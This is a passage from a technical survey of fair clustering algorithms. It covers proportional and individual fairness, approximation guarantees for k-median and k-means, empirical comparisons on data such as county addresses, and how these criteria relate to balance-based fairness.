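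1. Compute each agent's average distance in the fractional solution. Then group nearby agents together, moving each agent by at most four times its own average distance, until the remaining occupied locations are far apart.
2. Move every piece of a centre to the nearest occupied location. Each occupied location then has at least half a centre.
3. Shift the pieces between locations until each one has either exactly half a centre or a whole one. Shifting them towards the locations where a centre saves the most distance keeps the cost from rising.
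4. Open a centre wherever there is a whole one. Among the halves, choose which to open so that every location left without a centre has an open centre at its nearest occupied neighbour.

The objective value of the result is at most 8K. For fairness, take any location c and call γ · R(c) one unit. The program has placed a whole centre within one unit of c. Any agent within one unit of c can reach that centre by travelling at most 2 units, so the agent's average distance is at most 2. Step 1 moves the agent by at most 8 units, which leaves it within 9 units of c. After step 3, there is either a whole centre within 9 units of c or a half centre whose nearest occupied neighbour is at most 18 units away. If the half centre doesn't open, that neighbour does. Every location c therefore has an open centre within 9 + 18 = 27 units.

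The first fact implies that the final clustering is (27(1 + ρ) + 1)-proportionally fair. If an exactly fair clustering exists, ρ is 1 and the factor is 55. The cost guarantee is reasonable, but the fairness guarantee is very weak, because it permits a group whose members would all be fifty times closer to another location. If centres can go only at agents' locations, the 27 in the formula becomes 13, and the factor for ρ = 1 is 27.

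### Local search with critical balls

Mahabadi and Vakilian studied the corresponding problem for individual fairness, with the k-median or k-means cost. They start from a set of centres and improve it by swaps, which is a common approach to ordinary k-median. The difficulty is that a swap can leave somebody far from every centre. To prevent this, the algorithm marks certain balls and never lets one become empty:

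1. Choose a target β. Take the uncovered agent s with the smallest fair radius and draw a ball of radius β · r(s) around it. This is a critical ball.
2. Count agent i as covered if d(i, s) ≤ 6β · r(i). Repeat both steps until every agent is covered.
3. Start with centres in the middle of all the critical balls, and place any remaining centres one by one at the agent farthest from the existing ones.
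4. Exchange up to four centres at a time if this lowers the cost noticeably and leaves a centre in every critical ball. Stop when no such exchange exists.

As in Jung and colleagues' algorithm, the balls don't overlap, so there are at most k of them. Every β-individually fair clustering has a centre in each ball, because agent s needs a centre within β · r(s). So the rule in step 4 never excludes the β-individually fair clustering with the lowest objective value.

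The rule also limits every agent's distance to the nearest centre. Agent i is within 6β · r(i) of the middle, s, of some ball, and that ball contains a centre within β · r(s) of s. Since r(s) is at most r(i), agent i is within 7β · r(i) of a centre.

For the six people with β = 1, the critical balls are the single points a and b, so the search must keep a centre at each and can move only the third.

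The cost bound comes from comparing the final centres with the optimal centres, meaning those of the lowest-cost β-individually fair clustering. If we swap a few final centres for optimal ones, an agent whose optimal centre is added can use it. An agent whose current centre is removed, and whose optimal centre o is not added, can travel to o and then to the final centre nearest to o. That centre is at least as close to o as the agent's old centre is, so the new trip is longer than the old one by at most twice the agent's distance to o.

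Mahabadi and Vakilian construct a list of permitted exchanges in which every optimal centre comes in at least once and at most six times, while every final centre leaves at most 18 times. Suppose first that no exchange on the list would lower the cost at all. Adding up all the changes gives

0 ≤ 6 · (optimal cost) − (final cost) + 18 · 2 · (optimal cost),

so the final cost is at most 42 times the optimal cost. The algorithm ignores very small improvements so that it stops in reasonable time, and this doubles the factor to 84. The proof needs exchanges of up to four centres because an exchange that removes the only centre from a critical ball must also bring a new one into it, which can force further changes.

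The running time grows roughly as k⁵ · n⁴, so the method with its full guarantee is impractical even for a few thousand people.

### Which number is the cost?

Later papers improved both factors, but they write the pairs in different orders. Mahabadi and Vakilian's (84, 7) means a cost factor of 84 and a radius factor of 7. *Better Algorithms for Individually Fair k-Clustering* (Chakrabarty and Negahbani, 2021) puts the radius first. In its k-means pair, (8, 4), the 4 applies to the square root of the sum of squared distances, so the factor for the k-means cost is 4² = 16. The following table puts all the results in the same form, using the sum of squared distances for k-means.

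| Method | Radius factor | k-median cost factor | k-means cost factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahabadi and Vakilian, local search | 7 | 84 | a constant |
| Chakrabarty and Negahbani, linear program | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Vakilian and Yalçıner, reduction to matroid median | 3 | just over 7.08 | just over 256 |
| Bateni and colleagues, fast local search | 6 | not studied | a constant |

Chakrabarty and Negahbani use a linear program in which no agent i can use a location farther away than r(i). They then choose a set of representative agents and give every other agent i a representative within 2 · r(i). If agent i's representative u has less than a whole centre, the rounding might not open a centre there. But the program placed pieces adding up to a whole centre within r(i) of i, so at least one piece must belong to a different representative u′. That piece is within 3 · r(i) of u and at least as close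 to u′, so u and u′ are at most 6 · r(i) apart. The algorithm opens a centre at u or at the representative nearest to u, so agent i has a centre within (2 + 6) · r(i) = 8 · r(i).

Vakilian and Yalçıner (2021) give the best current result for k-median in general metric spaces, in *Improved Approximation Algorithms for Individually Fair Clustering*. They keep the critical balls but count agent i as covered only if it is within 2β · r(i) of the middle of a ball, instead of 6β · r(i). Any clustering with a centre in every ball then gives agent i a centre within 3β · r(i). The larger distance was needed only to analyse local search, which they replace with a reduction to another problem.

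For m critical balls, the reduction makes a list of the locations in each ball and one general list of all locations. A solution may take at most one centre from each ball's list and at most k − m from the general list. Adding a centre never makes a solution worse, so some optimal solution uses its full allowance and has a centre in every ball. Choosing centres under limits like these is a case of the matroid median problem, for which Krishnaswamy, Li and Sandeep had found an algorithm with an approximation factor of about 7.08 in 2018. In the example with six people, the lists are {a}, {b} and the general list, from which one centre may be chosen.

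For k-means, the choice is less clear. Vakilian and Yalçıner achieve a better radius factor than Chakrabarty and Negahbani (3 instead of 8) but a worse cost factor (256 instead of 16).

These algorithms are slow on large data sets. *A Scalable Algorithm for Individually Fair K-means Clustering* (Bateni, Epasto and colleagues, 2024) gives a local search whose running time is roughly proportional to n · k². Instead of trying every exchange, it picks a random agent, favouring those far from the current centres, and considers moving one existing centre to that agent's location. It rejects any move that would leave one of its protected balls without a centre. The ball around agent s has a radius of 3 · r(s), and every agent i is within 3 · r(i) of the middle of some ball, which gives the radius factor of 6. The cost factor is constant but large, since the proof shows that the algorithm makes progress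 only while the cost is more than 2,000 times the optimum.

### Can the radius factor fall below 3?

If cost doesn't matter and centres can go at agents' locations, Jung and colleagues' simple algorithm achieves a radius factor of 2. Vakilian and Yalçıner's method allows a factor of 3 to control the cost.

In 2026, Liu, Xu and Zhang claimed a better pair of factors for k-median, 4 for cost and 2 for radius. Their argument relied on a result for the facility location problem, where the number of centres isn't fixed but each one costs money to open. For that problem, they claimed to keep every agent within its exact radius at no more than twice the optimal cost.

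Dabas and colleagues show that this facility location result is impossible unless P = NP. Their proof starts from the set cover problem, which asks for the smallest number of given sets that together contain every element. Each set becomes a possible facility, and each element becomes two clients with radius 1. A client is at distance 1 from the facilities whose sets contain its element and at distance 3 from the others. If the radius factor is below 3, every client must use a facility at distance 1, so the open facilities form a set cover. When opening costs are high, a low-cost solution gives a small cover, but no fast algorithm can guarantee a cover within a constant factor of the smallest one unless P = NP.

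Dabas and colleagues also give an example with 62 elements on which the published algorithm opens five facilities when two are enough. The obstacle disappears at a radius factor of exactly 3, because a client may then use any facility, and they give an algorithm for that case with a cost factor of 1.725.

Their hardness proof concerns facility location, so it does not rule out a radius factor below 3 for k-median when centres can go at agents' locations. A space has fixed doubling dimension if a fixed number of balls of half the radius can cover any ball. In such spaces, which include the plane, Wu, Feng and Wang (2026) come close to the ideal, with a cost factor of 1 + ε and a radius factor of 2 + ε for any small ε > 0.

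In general metric spaces, fairness still makes approximation harder. *A (2+ε)-Approximation Algorithm for Metric k-Median* (2025) achieves a cost factor of just over 2 without a fairness constraint, compared with 7.08 under individual fairness.

### Different radii and further limits

Part of the difficulty is that agents have different radii. Better cost factors are known when all agents have the same radius, so that the planner only limits the longest trip. In that case, Chi, Guo and Jia (2025) achieve a cost factor just over 3 with a radius factor of 7. Bajpai and Chekuri (2022), in *Bicriteria Approximation Algorithms for Priority Matroid Median*, explain why different radii are harder. Rounding methods usually process agents in order of their average distance in the fractional solution, which also works for fairness when the radius is the same for everyone. But when radii differ, one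 agent may have a tiny average distance and a huge radius while another has a larger average distance and a small radius, so no single order suits both cost and fairness.

Planners may face additional limits, such as a maximum number of parks in each district. Vakilian and Yalçıner's reduction then fails because it already uses such limits to protect the critical balls, and the problem with two independent sets of limits has no good approximation. Bajpai and Chekuri instead round a linear program directly, which gives a cost factor of 12 with a radius factor of 21, or a cost factor of 8 with a radius factor of 36. They conjecture that a radius factor of 3 is possible with some constant cost factor.

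### Leaving some people out

The fairness conflict for the six people disappears if the planner may ignore one person. Without the person at d, centres at a, b and c reduce every distance to zero. Removing the point at d makes sense if it is a data error, but if it is a real person, the planner has resolved the conflict by ignoring someone whom the clustering that minimises the objective would have served.

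Maity, Das and Dasgupta (2025), in *Local Search-based Individually Fair Clustering with Outliers*, develop this approach for k-means. In their example, a bank groups its customers into segments, and a few people with abnormal spending or faulty records could change the loan offers that everyone else in their segment receives. Their algorithm takes the number m of suspected outliers as an input. It first discards the m agents with the largest fair radii, for whom the individual fairness guarantee is weakest. It then runs a version of Bateni and colleagues' local search and also discards agents who remain far from every centre. The cost is within a constant factor of the optimum, and the number of agents discarded is bounded but can exceed m.

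Discarding the agents with the largest fair radii before clustering is less suitable for parks and hospitals, because it removes the rural population. Those agents are the people in the most sparsely populated areas.

### Carrying guarantees from one criterion to the other

If centres can go only at agents' locations, R(c) is the fair radius of the agent at c. The fourth condition in Chen and colleagues' program then requires the clustering to be γ-individually fair, but allows fractional centres. Their rounding therefore also solves, within a factor of 8 in cost and 13 in radius, the problem that Mahabadi and Vakilian studied a year later.

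The opposite direction is more useful, because the later methods for individual fairness have much better constants. Suppose we want a cheap ρ-proportionally fair clustering:

1. Any ρ-proportionally fair clustering is (1 + ρ)-individually fair. The cheapest (1 + ρ)-individually fair clustering therefore costs no more than the cheapest ρ-proportionally fair one.
2. Run Vakilian and Yalçıner's algorithm with the target β = 1 + ρ. The result is 3(1 + ρ)-individually fair, and its cost is at most about 7.08 times the benchmark.
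3. A clustering that is 3(1 + ρ)-individually fair is also (3(1 + ρ) + 1)-proportionally fair.

This improves on Chen and colleagues' rounding in both cost and fairness:

| Benchmark | Proportional fairness, Chen and colleagues (cost factor 8) | Proportional fairness through individual fairness (cost factor 7.08) |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest exactly fair clustering, ρ = 1 | 27 | 7 |
| Cheapest 2-proportionally fair clustering, ρ = 2 | 40 | 10 |

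The first row applies only if an exactly fair clustering exists. The second always applies, by the theorem of Cookson and colleagues.

The target in step 2 has to be 1 + ρ, even for ρ = 1, because a clustering can be exactly proportionally fair but only 2-individually fair, as in the example with agents on a grid. The best exactly proportionally fair clustering may therefore have a lower cost than every exactly individually fair one. An algorithm whose cost is low only compared with exactly individually fair clusterings could then have a far higher cost than the best exactly proportionally fair one.

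Parks that can go only on vacant lots need a different method, because Chen and colleagues' rounding moves centres to agents' locations and Vakilian and Yalçıner's algorithm opens them there. Chen and colleagues' two facts about R(c) still hold, and Bajpai and Chekuri's algorithm allows centres and people to be in different places. It also allows people with zero weight, who have a radius but add nothing to the cost. Placing one such imaginary person with a radius of (1 + ρ) · R(c) at every vacant lot c, and giving the real residents no limit, turns the proportional fairness condition into a set of personal radii. The algorithm then finds a (21(1 + ρ) + 1)-proportionally fair clustering with at most 12 times the cost of the lowest-cost ρ-proportionally fair one. For ρ = 1, the fairness factor is 43.

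## What the trade-off looks like on real data

In theory, the cheapest fair clustering can cost any multiple of the cheapest clustering overall. Approximation factors such as 7 or 40 also describe worst cases, which a real population may never come near. To find out how strong the conflict usually is, researchers run fair algorithms and ordinary k-means or k-median heuristics on the same data and compare the results. Five such studies used the following data:

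| Study | What a point stands for | Points in each run |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | iris flowers; diabetes patients; records of network traffic | 150; 768; 100,000 |
| Jung and colleagues | street addresses in two American counties | 537,514; 370,776 |
| Mahabadi and Vakilian | hospital patients; bank customers; census respondents | 1,000 |
| Li and colleagues | user locations in a Finnish town; random points | 6,014; 1,000 and 5,000 |
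| Cookson, Shah and Yu | iris flowers; diabetes patients; census respondents | 150; 100; 100 |

Only the addresses and the user locations are places on a map. In the other data sets, a point is a list of measurements, such as age and blood pressure, and the distance between two points is how much their lists differ. A nearby centre doesn't benefit a flower, and nobody asked the patients or bank customers whether it would benefit them. Experiments on these data show how the algorithms behave, but not how much anyone would gain from a fairer result.

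### Flowers, patients and network traffic

Chen and colleagues compared Greedy Capture, k-means++ (Lloyd's algorithm with improved starting centres) and their own search method, Local Capture. Local Capture repeatedly opens a centre where a group can block and closes the centre that the fewest agents use.

The two villages on which Greedy Capture reaches its worst factor show how this helps. Each village has agents at 0, 1.41 and 3.37 and allows centres at 1 and 2.39. With three centres, every starting set has both locations in one village and a single location in the other. If the single centre is at 1, nobody can block, even at α = 1. If it is at 2.39, the agents at 0 and 1.41 can block with location 1, so Local Capture opens a centre there and closes the centre at 2.39 in the other village, which only one agent uses. Both villages then have a centre at 1 and the clustering is exactly fair,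 whereas Greedy Capture ends with a factor of about 2.39. However, Local Capture ignores total distance, except that it favours keeping centres with many users.

On the iris data, Local Capture and k-means++ found an exactly proportionally fair clustering for every k in the experiment, with similar k-means objective values. The data contain 50 flowers from each of three species and no remote points to attract centres. Greedy Capture, the only one of the three methods with a worst-case guarantee, did not always find an exactly fair clustering even here.

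The diabetes data set has 768 patients, with features including glucose level, blood pressure, age and skin thickness. On these data, k-means++ was no longer always exactly fair. Local Capture always had a fairness factor below 1.01, so no group that met the quota could bring every member even 1% closer to a center. Its k-means objective was visibly higher than that of k-means++, but generally of the same order of magnitude.

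The third data set, from the 1999 KDD Cup, records normal network traffic and 22 types of attack. The two goals conflicted on this data: the fairness factor of k-means++ was between 1,000 and 10,000 times that of Local Capture, while Local Capture's k-means objective was larger than that of k-means++ by a similar factor. Because k-means squares the distances, this corresponds to typical distances from points to their centers that are about 30 to 100 times as long under Local Capture.

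Chen and colleagues suspect that outliers are responsible. Normal traffic and two of the attack types make up 98.3% of the records, and the other 20 types make up the rest. This resembles the nine villages and nine hermits, where the k-means optimum gives remote individuals their own centres and makes large groups share. Automated attacks also tend to produce many nearly identical records. A new centre in the middle of such a group would cut its members' distances almost to zero, so any clustering without a centre there has a very large fairness factor.

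The exact factors for the network data are uncertain because the full problem was too large for Local Capture. Chen and colleagues ran it on 5,000 of the 100,000 records, with 400 possible locations for centres, and audited both methods against another 400 locations. An audit of this size can miss the worst violation, but sampling error is unlikely to explain a gap of three orders of magnitude.

### How many extra centres would satisfy both goals?

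A ratio of costs says little about what a planner would have to do to resolve the conflict. Chen and colleagues therefore also counted the extra centres needed to make a clustering both fair and cheap:

1. Combine the k centres from Local Capture with the k centres from k-means++.
2. Remove centres one at a time, as long as the fairness factor stays within 1.2 times that of Local Capture and the k-means cost stays within 1.5 times that of k-means++.
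3. Count how many centres more than k are left.

The quota remains n/k for the original k, so the extra centres do not let smaller groups claim one. The number of extra centres needed is between 0 and k, and a higher number means a stronger conflict. For the villages and hermits with ten centres, it is 8 if the hermits live 300 km away. Fairness requires a centre in each of the nine villages, and leaving even one hermit without a centre would add 90,000 to a k-means cost that may not exceed 5,280.

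On the network data, for k up to 10, three extra centres were always enough to come close to both the fairest result and the lowest k-means objective. The ratio between the k-means objectives is so high because a few remote points contribute almost all of the objective, and a few centres are enough to serve them.

This measure is most useful when k is flexible, as in grouping customers or network records. When the centers are parks or hospitals, adding three could raise the construction budget by 30%.

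### A hundred centres for half a million addresses

Jung and colleagues tested individual fairness on the addresses of Fairfax County, Virginia, a mostly suburban area near Washington, and Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which contains Pittsburgh. Population density varies widely within both counties, and in Fairfax it ranges from 56 to 23,397 people per square kilometre across census tracts. With 100 centres, an address's fair radius is the distance that covers its nearest 5,376 addresses in Fairfax or 3,708 in Allegheny.

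They used the variant of their algorithm that searches for a low fairness factor, and compared it with heuristics for the three classic objectives. The table gives the worst ratio of any address's distance to its fair radius, the three costs, and the standard deviation of the number of addresses per centre:

| County and method | Worst ratio | k-means cost (km²) | k-median cost (m) | k-center cost (km) | Spread of loads |
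|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairfax, fair algorithm | **1.34** | 1.81 | 1,374 | 10.0 | **1,032** |
| Fairfax, k-means | 1.46 | **1.14** | **1,217** | 5.7 | 1,344 |
| Fairfax, k-median | 1.80 | 1.61 | 1,393 | 6.4 | 1,630 |
| Fairfax, k-center | 2.58 | 2.03 | 1,676 | **2.9** | 2,758 |
| Allegheny, fair algorithm | **1.34** | 3.60 | 1,903 | 11.6 | **1,697** |
| Allegheny, k-means | 1.57 | **2.08** | **1,632** | 6.2 | 2,274 |
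| Allegheny, k-median | 1.91 | 3.02 | 1,841 | 7.8 | 1,923 |
| Allegheny, k-center | 2.68 | 3.76 | 2,272 | **3.8** | 5,691 |

The k-means and k-median costs are per address, but they cannot both be based on the same straight-line distances, because an average distance never exceeds the square root of the average squared distance. For k-means in Fairfax, that root is 1,066 metres, but the k-median cost is 1,217 metres. The k-median column may use grid distances instead. Comparisons within a column are still informative.

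Compared with k-means, the fair algorithm lowered the worst ratio by 8% in Fairfax and 15% in Allegheny. Its k-means cost was 1.6 and 1.7 times as high, and its k-median cost was 13% and 17% higher. The longest trip almost doubled. Jung and colleagues point out that only a few residents of very sparse areas make such long trips, and that the algorithm puts more centres in dense areas in return.

K-means can be arbitrarily unfair in theory, but its worst ratios here were 1.46 and 1.57, below the factor of 2 that Jung and colleagues' algorithm guarantees. The k-center heuristic was the least fair by this measure in both counties, even though its objective is to minimize the largest distance from any person to their nearest center.

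The fair algorithm also had a lower k-median cost than the k-median heuristic in Fairfax, 1,374 to 1,393. This happened because the heuristic, a version of Lloyd's algorithm that uses medians instead of means, is weak. Even the k-means solution had a lower k-median cost in both counties, so the heuristic was far from the optimum. A comparison with only this heuristic could have wrongly suggested that fairness does not raise the k-median cost.

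The fair algorithm produced more even loads than k-means, as Jung and colleagues had hoped. In Fairfax, the average centre serves 5,375 addresses, and the standard deviation of the load was 19% of that average under the fair algorithm and 25% under k-means. In Allegheny, the figures were 46% and 61%. Individual fairness does not require even loads, so this result may not hold elsewhere.

### Lower costs for slightly less fairness

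Jung and colleagues' algorithm stops once it finds a low fairness factor, without optimizing the clustering cost. Another clustering with the same factor may have a lower cost, so the figures for the two counties may overstate how much fairness raises the cost.

Mahabadi and Vakilian tested how far the clustering objective can be lowered. They ran Jung and colleagues' algorithm, took its fairness factor as the target β for their own local search, and compared the two results. To save time, the local search exchanged only one centre at a time instead of up to four. It also used a stricter rule for covering agents, with a factor of 3 instead of 6. They drew samples of 1,000 points from three data sets and varied k from 5 to 30. One of these, the diabetes data set, comes from 130 American hospitals and is unrelated to the 768 patients in Chen and colleagues' experiment.

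| Data | k-median cost lower by a factor of | Worst ratio higher by a factor of | k-means cost lower by a factor of | Worst ratio higher by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital patients | 1.40 | 1.13 | 2.93 | 1.14 |
| Bank customers | 2.25 | 1.50 | 2.32 | 1.85 |
| Census respondents | 1.93 | 1.16 | 1.73 | 1.48 |
| Average | 1.86 | 1.26 | 2.33 | 1.49 |

For k-median, the local search almost halved the cost but raised the worst ratio by about a quarter. Its target was the other algorithm's worst ratio, so the worst-ratio columns also show how far it exceeded that target. The proof allows the original version of the algorithm to exceed its target by a factor of 7, but the average factor in the experiments was never above 1.85.

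The experiment compares two fair algorithms but does not include ordinary k-median or k-means. It therefore shows how much worse the simpler algorithm can do on these objectives than the other, but not how much fairness itself worsens them. The choice of features is also a problem, because the census data include each respondent's survey weight, the number of people that respondent represents. Two people with similar weights may have nothing else in common, yet including the weight in the distance makes them count as more alike.

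### Handing out the leftover centres by population

Greedy Capture often opens fewer than k centres, and the planner has to decide where to put the rest. Li and colleagues let the size of each cluster decide:

1. Run Greedy Capture and assign every agent to the nearest open centre.
2. Give each cluster one centre for every full quota of n/k members.
3. Give the remaining centres, one each, to the clusters with the most members left over. Some parliaments distribute their last seats in this way.
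4. Within each cluster, discard the original centre and place the allotted centres by k-means or k-median.

This solves the problem of placing two centres for the two towns with 60% and 40% of the people. Greedy Capture may open one centre in the larger town and assign everyone to it. That single cluster then contains two quotas, so it receives two centres, and k-median puts one in each town if the towns are far enough apart.

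Li and colleagues also tried the method on 1,000 random points in three groups of about 20%, 30% and 50%. With k = 10, Greedy Capture opened only four centres. The two-stage method gave the groups two, three and five centres, in line with their sizes. Running k-means++ directly gave the groups four, three and three, so half the points shared three centres.

The last step considers only cost, so Greedy Capture's guarantees do not automatically apply to the final result. Li and colleagues measured fairness by the transferable core, which compares a group's total distance before and after a move. The size factor is the smallest multiple of the quota at which no group that large can reduce its total distance by moving. The gain factor is the largest factor by which a group that meets the quota can reduce its total distance.

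Their real data are 6,014 user locations in the Finnish town of Joensuu, from a benchmark collection called Mopsi. For ten centres and the k-means objective, the results were:

| Method | Size factor | Gain factor | k-means cost relative to k-means++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage method | 1.49 | 1.45 | 1.42 |
| k-means++ | 1.65 | 1.67 | 1 |

The quota is 602 people. Under k-means++, groups of up to about 990 people could reduce their total distance by moving to a new centre, compared with about 900 under the two-stage method. This is a modest improvement for a 42% increase in the clustering objective. For k from 8 to 17, the two-stage method was usually fairer than k-means++, but in a few cases it was slightly less fair.

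For every k from 8 to 17, both the two-stage method and an ordinary k-median heuristic produced clusterings in the exact transferable core, so no group had grounds to complain under that criterion. At k = 10, the two-stage method's k-median objective was 38% higher than the heuristic's. The planner could have audited the ordinary k-median solution first and seen that this increase was unnecessary to meet the criterion.

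On the synthetic data, the two-stage method often produced clusterings that were fairer and had a lower objective value than those from the standard heuristics. In these cases, the standard heuristics had not found the optimum, and Greedy Capture gave the search a better starting clustering than it would have found by itself.

### Is k-median fairer than k-means?

Cookson, Shah and Yu also found that a method based on unsquared distances came close to fairness. In their experiments, an agent's loss was λ times its distance to the farthest member of its cluster plus (1 − λ) times its distance to the centre. They compared k-means++ and k-medoids, a version of k-median that places centres at data points, with two fair algorithms. One runs the centre-free version of Greedy Capture and then gives each cluster a centre. The other starts with ordinary Greedy Capture and lets agents change clusters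 if this doesn't hurt the other members too much.

When the other members of a cluster matter, a simple count is not enough for an audit, so Cookson, Shah and Yu used integer programming to search for the worst blocking coalition. This method is exact but slow, so for the patients and census respondents they used samples of 100 points, repeated 40 times. They varied k from 5 to 25 with λ = 0.5, and λ from 0.1 to 0.9 with k = 15.

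Both fair algorithms came close to the exact core on all three data sets, far better than their worst-case guarantees. Their objective values were slightly higher than those of the standard methods, and the difference was smallest when there were many clusters or when the centre mattered most. The algorithm that lets agents switch was as fair as the other and had consistently lower objective values.

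Of the two standard methods, k-means++ had poor fairness, especially for large k and when the centre mattered most. The other, k-medoids, was almost as fair as the algorithms designed for fairness when the centre mattered most, but it became less fair as the weight on companions increased. This fits Caragiannis and colleagues' earlier finding that k-medoids performs poorly when only companions matter.

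Outliers may explain the difference between k-means and k-median. In the example with villages and hermits, the hermits take priority at a much shorter distance under k-means than under k-median. Because k-median doesn't square distances, remote points have less influence and more centres are left for large groups. The Joensuu results also fit this explanation.

The county data suggest the opposite, since the k-median heuristic had a worse ratio than k-means in both counties. But that heuristic did poorly on the k-median objective, and the experiment measured individual fairness, which a single address can violate. The evidence therefore suggests trying a good k-median method before a specialised fair algorithm, and auditing the result for fairness.

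These findings come from small samples and may not generalize to large populations. With 100 points and 25 clusters, a group of four meets the quota. In a city of a million people, the quota for 25 clusters would be 40,000, and a group that large is much less likely to include only people with nearly identical interests.

### Millions of points and another kind of fairness

The largest recent comparison of this type uses a different fairness criterion. In *Highly-Efficient Large-Scale k-means with Individual Fairness*, Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) define "individual fairness" as the members of a cluster being at similar distances from its centre, measured by the variance of those distances. This definition does not involve the fair radius. They tested two new methods against six others on twelve real data sets. By their measures, the new methods were fairer, had lower cost, and ran up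 to thousands of times faster.

Their first method changes the k-means objective. For a cluster with centre c, it minimises

(1/t) · ln( (1/n) · Σ exp(t · d(i, c)²) ),

where the sum runs over all n agents and those outside the cluster count as being at distance 0. When t is close to 0, this is the ordinary k-means cost divided by n. As t grows, the farthest members count more and more, until only the largest distance matters. For the five agents at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 14 with one centre, raising t moves the best location from 4, the k-means optimum, towards 7, the k-center optimum.

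This moves the centre away from the four people on the left, who all prefer a centre at 3 to one at 4. Unlike proportional fairness, which protects large groups from the influence of remote people, this method increases that influence.

People can still have serious complaints when distances within each cluster are equal. In the example with 300 people, parks at 0, 20 and 1000.5 give zero variance in distance within every cluster, because the 200 townspeople are all 0.5 units from their park. Parks at 10, 1000 and 1001 also give zero variance, so the measure is the same for a plan that both towns can block and a plan that nobody can.

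An earlier version of the work, *Efficient k-means with Individual Fairness via Exponential Tilting* (Zhu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), gives more detail. Its experiments on cost and fairness used ten samples of 1,000 points from each of eight data sets. With t up to 0.1, the new method had a lower k-means cost than four algorithms based on the fair radius, including those of Jung and colleagues and Mahabadi and Vakilian. On one set of spatial coordinates, all four had a higher variance and longer maximum distances than plain k-means++.

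Zhu and colleagues conclude that the fair radius can make things worse for people in sparse areas. It entitles dense areas to more facilities, which may then attract more residents and lead to more facilities. Defenders of the fair radius can reply that dense areas receive more centres because more people live there, and that equal distances would give each rural resident a far larger share of the budget than each city resident. The experiment cannot settle this, because it measures only the kind of fairness the new method is designed to achieve and does not report anyone's distance relative to their fair radius.

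The 2024 timings show why early studies relied on small samples. On 10,000 census records, the new method took 4 seconds, Mahabadi and Vakilian's local search took about 4 minutes, and Chakrabarty and Negahbani's linear program took almost 3 hours. At 90,000 records, both older methods ran out of memory on a computer with 64 gigabytes because they store the distance between every pair of points. The new method clustered 5 million mortgage records in 32 minutes.

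Algorithms for the fair radius have since become faster. *Linear Time Algorithms for Individually Fair k-means via Multi-Swap Local Search* (Cui, Feng and Huang, 2026) presents a method whose running time grows in proportion to the number of points, and tests it on data sets of up to 100 million points. Speed is therefore no longer a reason to test individual fairness on 1,000 points when data on a whole population are available.

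### From addresses to people

The county experiment comes closest to a real planning problem, but Jung and colleagues note that it uses addresses, not people. Suppose the average address in Fairfax has two residents, so that a centre serves about 10,750 people on average. A district with 4,000 addresses and three residents at each has 12,000 people, enough for a quota, but only about three quarters of the 5,376 addresses that the experiment requires. Counting addresses therefore makes the fair radius too large in districts with large households, and a clustering may look fair there when it is not.

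The researchers also chose the number of centres, k, which determines which groups are large enough to claim one. With 100 centres, a Fairfax neighbourhood of 20,000 addresses is entitled to three. With ten, a group needs 53,752 addresses to claim a centre, so the same neighbourhood has no claim of its own. A trade-off measured at one value of k may not hold at another, so results for 100 bus shelters may not apply to a county planning three hospitals.

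Straight-line distance can also misrepresent access. A hospital across a river may be close on the map but far by road, and a resident without a car may care more about a bus line than distance. Jung and colleagues suggest using travel times and the available means of transport, or mobile-phone data on where people go.

Finally, none of the experiments measures harm. A worst ratio of 1.46 instead of 1.34 might mean a few more minutes on the bus for one household or a dangerous delay for thousands, because the ratio does not measure how many people are affected or what a longer trip does to them. To measure harm, researchers would need to link distances to outcomes such as missed medical appointments, or ask the members of a blocking coalition whether they would want the alternative center.

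## How these criteria relate to other ideas of fairness in machine learning

Proportional and individual fairness depend only on distances, whereas most research on fair clustering focuses on protecting groups defined by attributes such as race or sex. In *Fair Clustering*, Dickerson, Esmaeili and colleagues (2024) count at least seven definitions of fairness in the field and criticize the researchers who proposed them for rarely examining how they relate. Several of these definitions conflict with proportional fairness, and in some cases no clustering can satisfy both.

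### Balance within every cluster

In *Fair Clustering Through Fairlets*, Chierichetti, Kumar and colleagues (2018) colour each person red or blue. A cluster's balance is the number of people of its less common colour divided by the number of its more common colour, so it is 1 for an even mix and 0 if everyone has the same colour. The balance of a clustering is the balance of its least balanced cluster. The planner looks for the clustering with the lowest objective value among those whose balance reaches a chosen level. Later versions allow more than two groups and set a minimum and a maximum share for each.

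The US legal doctrine of disparate impact motivates the requirement that every cluster have the same mix of colours (protected groups). Under this doctrine, a rule can be discriminatory without mentioning race or sex if its effects fall much more heavily on one group. A company may use people's clusters as an input to later decisions, for example about loans. If the mix is the same in every cluster, a person's cluster reveals nothing about their colour.

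To balance the colours in each cluster, the algorithm needs everyone's colour as input, and it may have to assign some people to a centre that is not their nearest. When there are equal numbers of red and blue people, Chierichetti and colleagues pair each red person with a blue one, keeping the longest distance within a pair as short as possible, and then cluster the pairs. The largest distance from any person to their centre, which k-center minimises, is then at most three times that in the best perfectly balanced clustering.

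Requiring every cluster to have the same mix of groups can conflict with proportional fairness. Suppose 500 red people live within 1 km of the middle of one town, and 500 blue people live within 1 km of the middle of another town 100 km away. Five centres can be placed at people's homes, so the quota for claiming a centre is 200 people. The centres in one of the two towns must serve at least 500 people. If every cluster is half red and half blue, at least 250 of these people come from the other town and travel almost 100 km. They are enough to claim a centre in the middle of their own town, which would be within 1 km of them all.

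This simplifies a proof by Dickerson, Esmaeili and colleagues (2023) in *Doubly Constrained Fair Clustering*. For every k of at least 5 and every α, they construct a population in which no balanced clustering is α-proportionally fair, even if each cluster may miss its target mix by a number of people proportional to n/k. The same conflict arises for individual fairness with as few as two centres.

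In the example with two towns, balance is a poor idea if the centres are parks and more defensible if they are schools, where a mixed intake may be worth a longer trip. Balance can also mislead analysts. An analyst who flags everyone far from their assigned centre as an anomaly will flag the people the balance rule sent far away, who may mostly belong to one group. In a 2024 critique, Dickerson and colleagues also object to balancing medical records by race or sex, because a disease may affect these groups differently and balanced clusters can hide this.

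### Diverse centres

A planner can also apply quotas to the chosen centres instead of the clusters. For a citizens' panel, this means reserving seats for certain groups.

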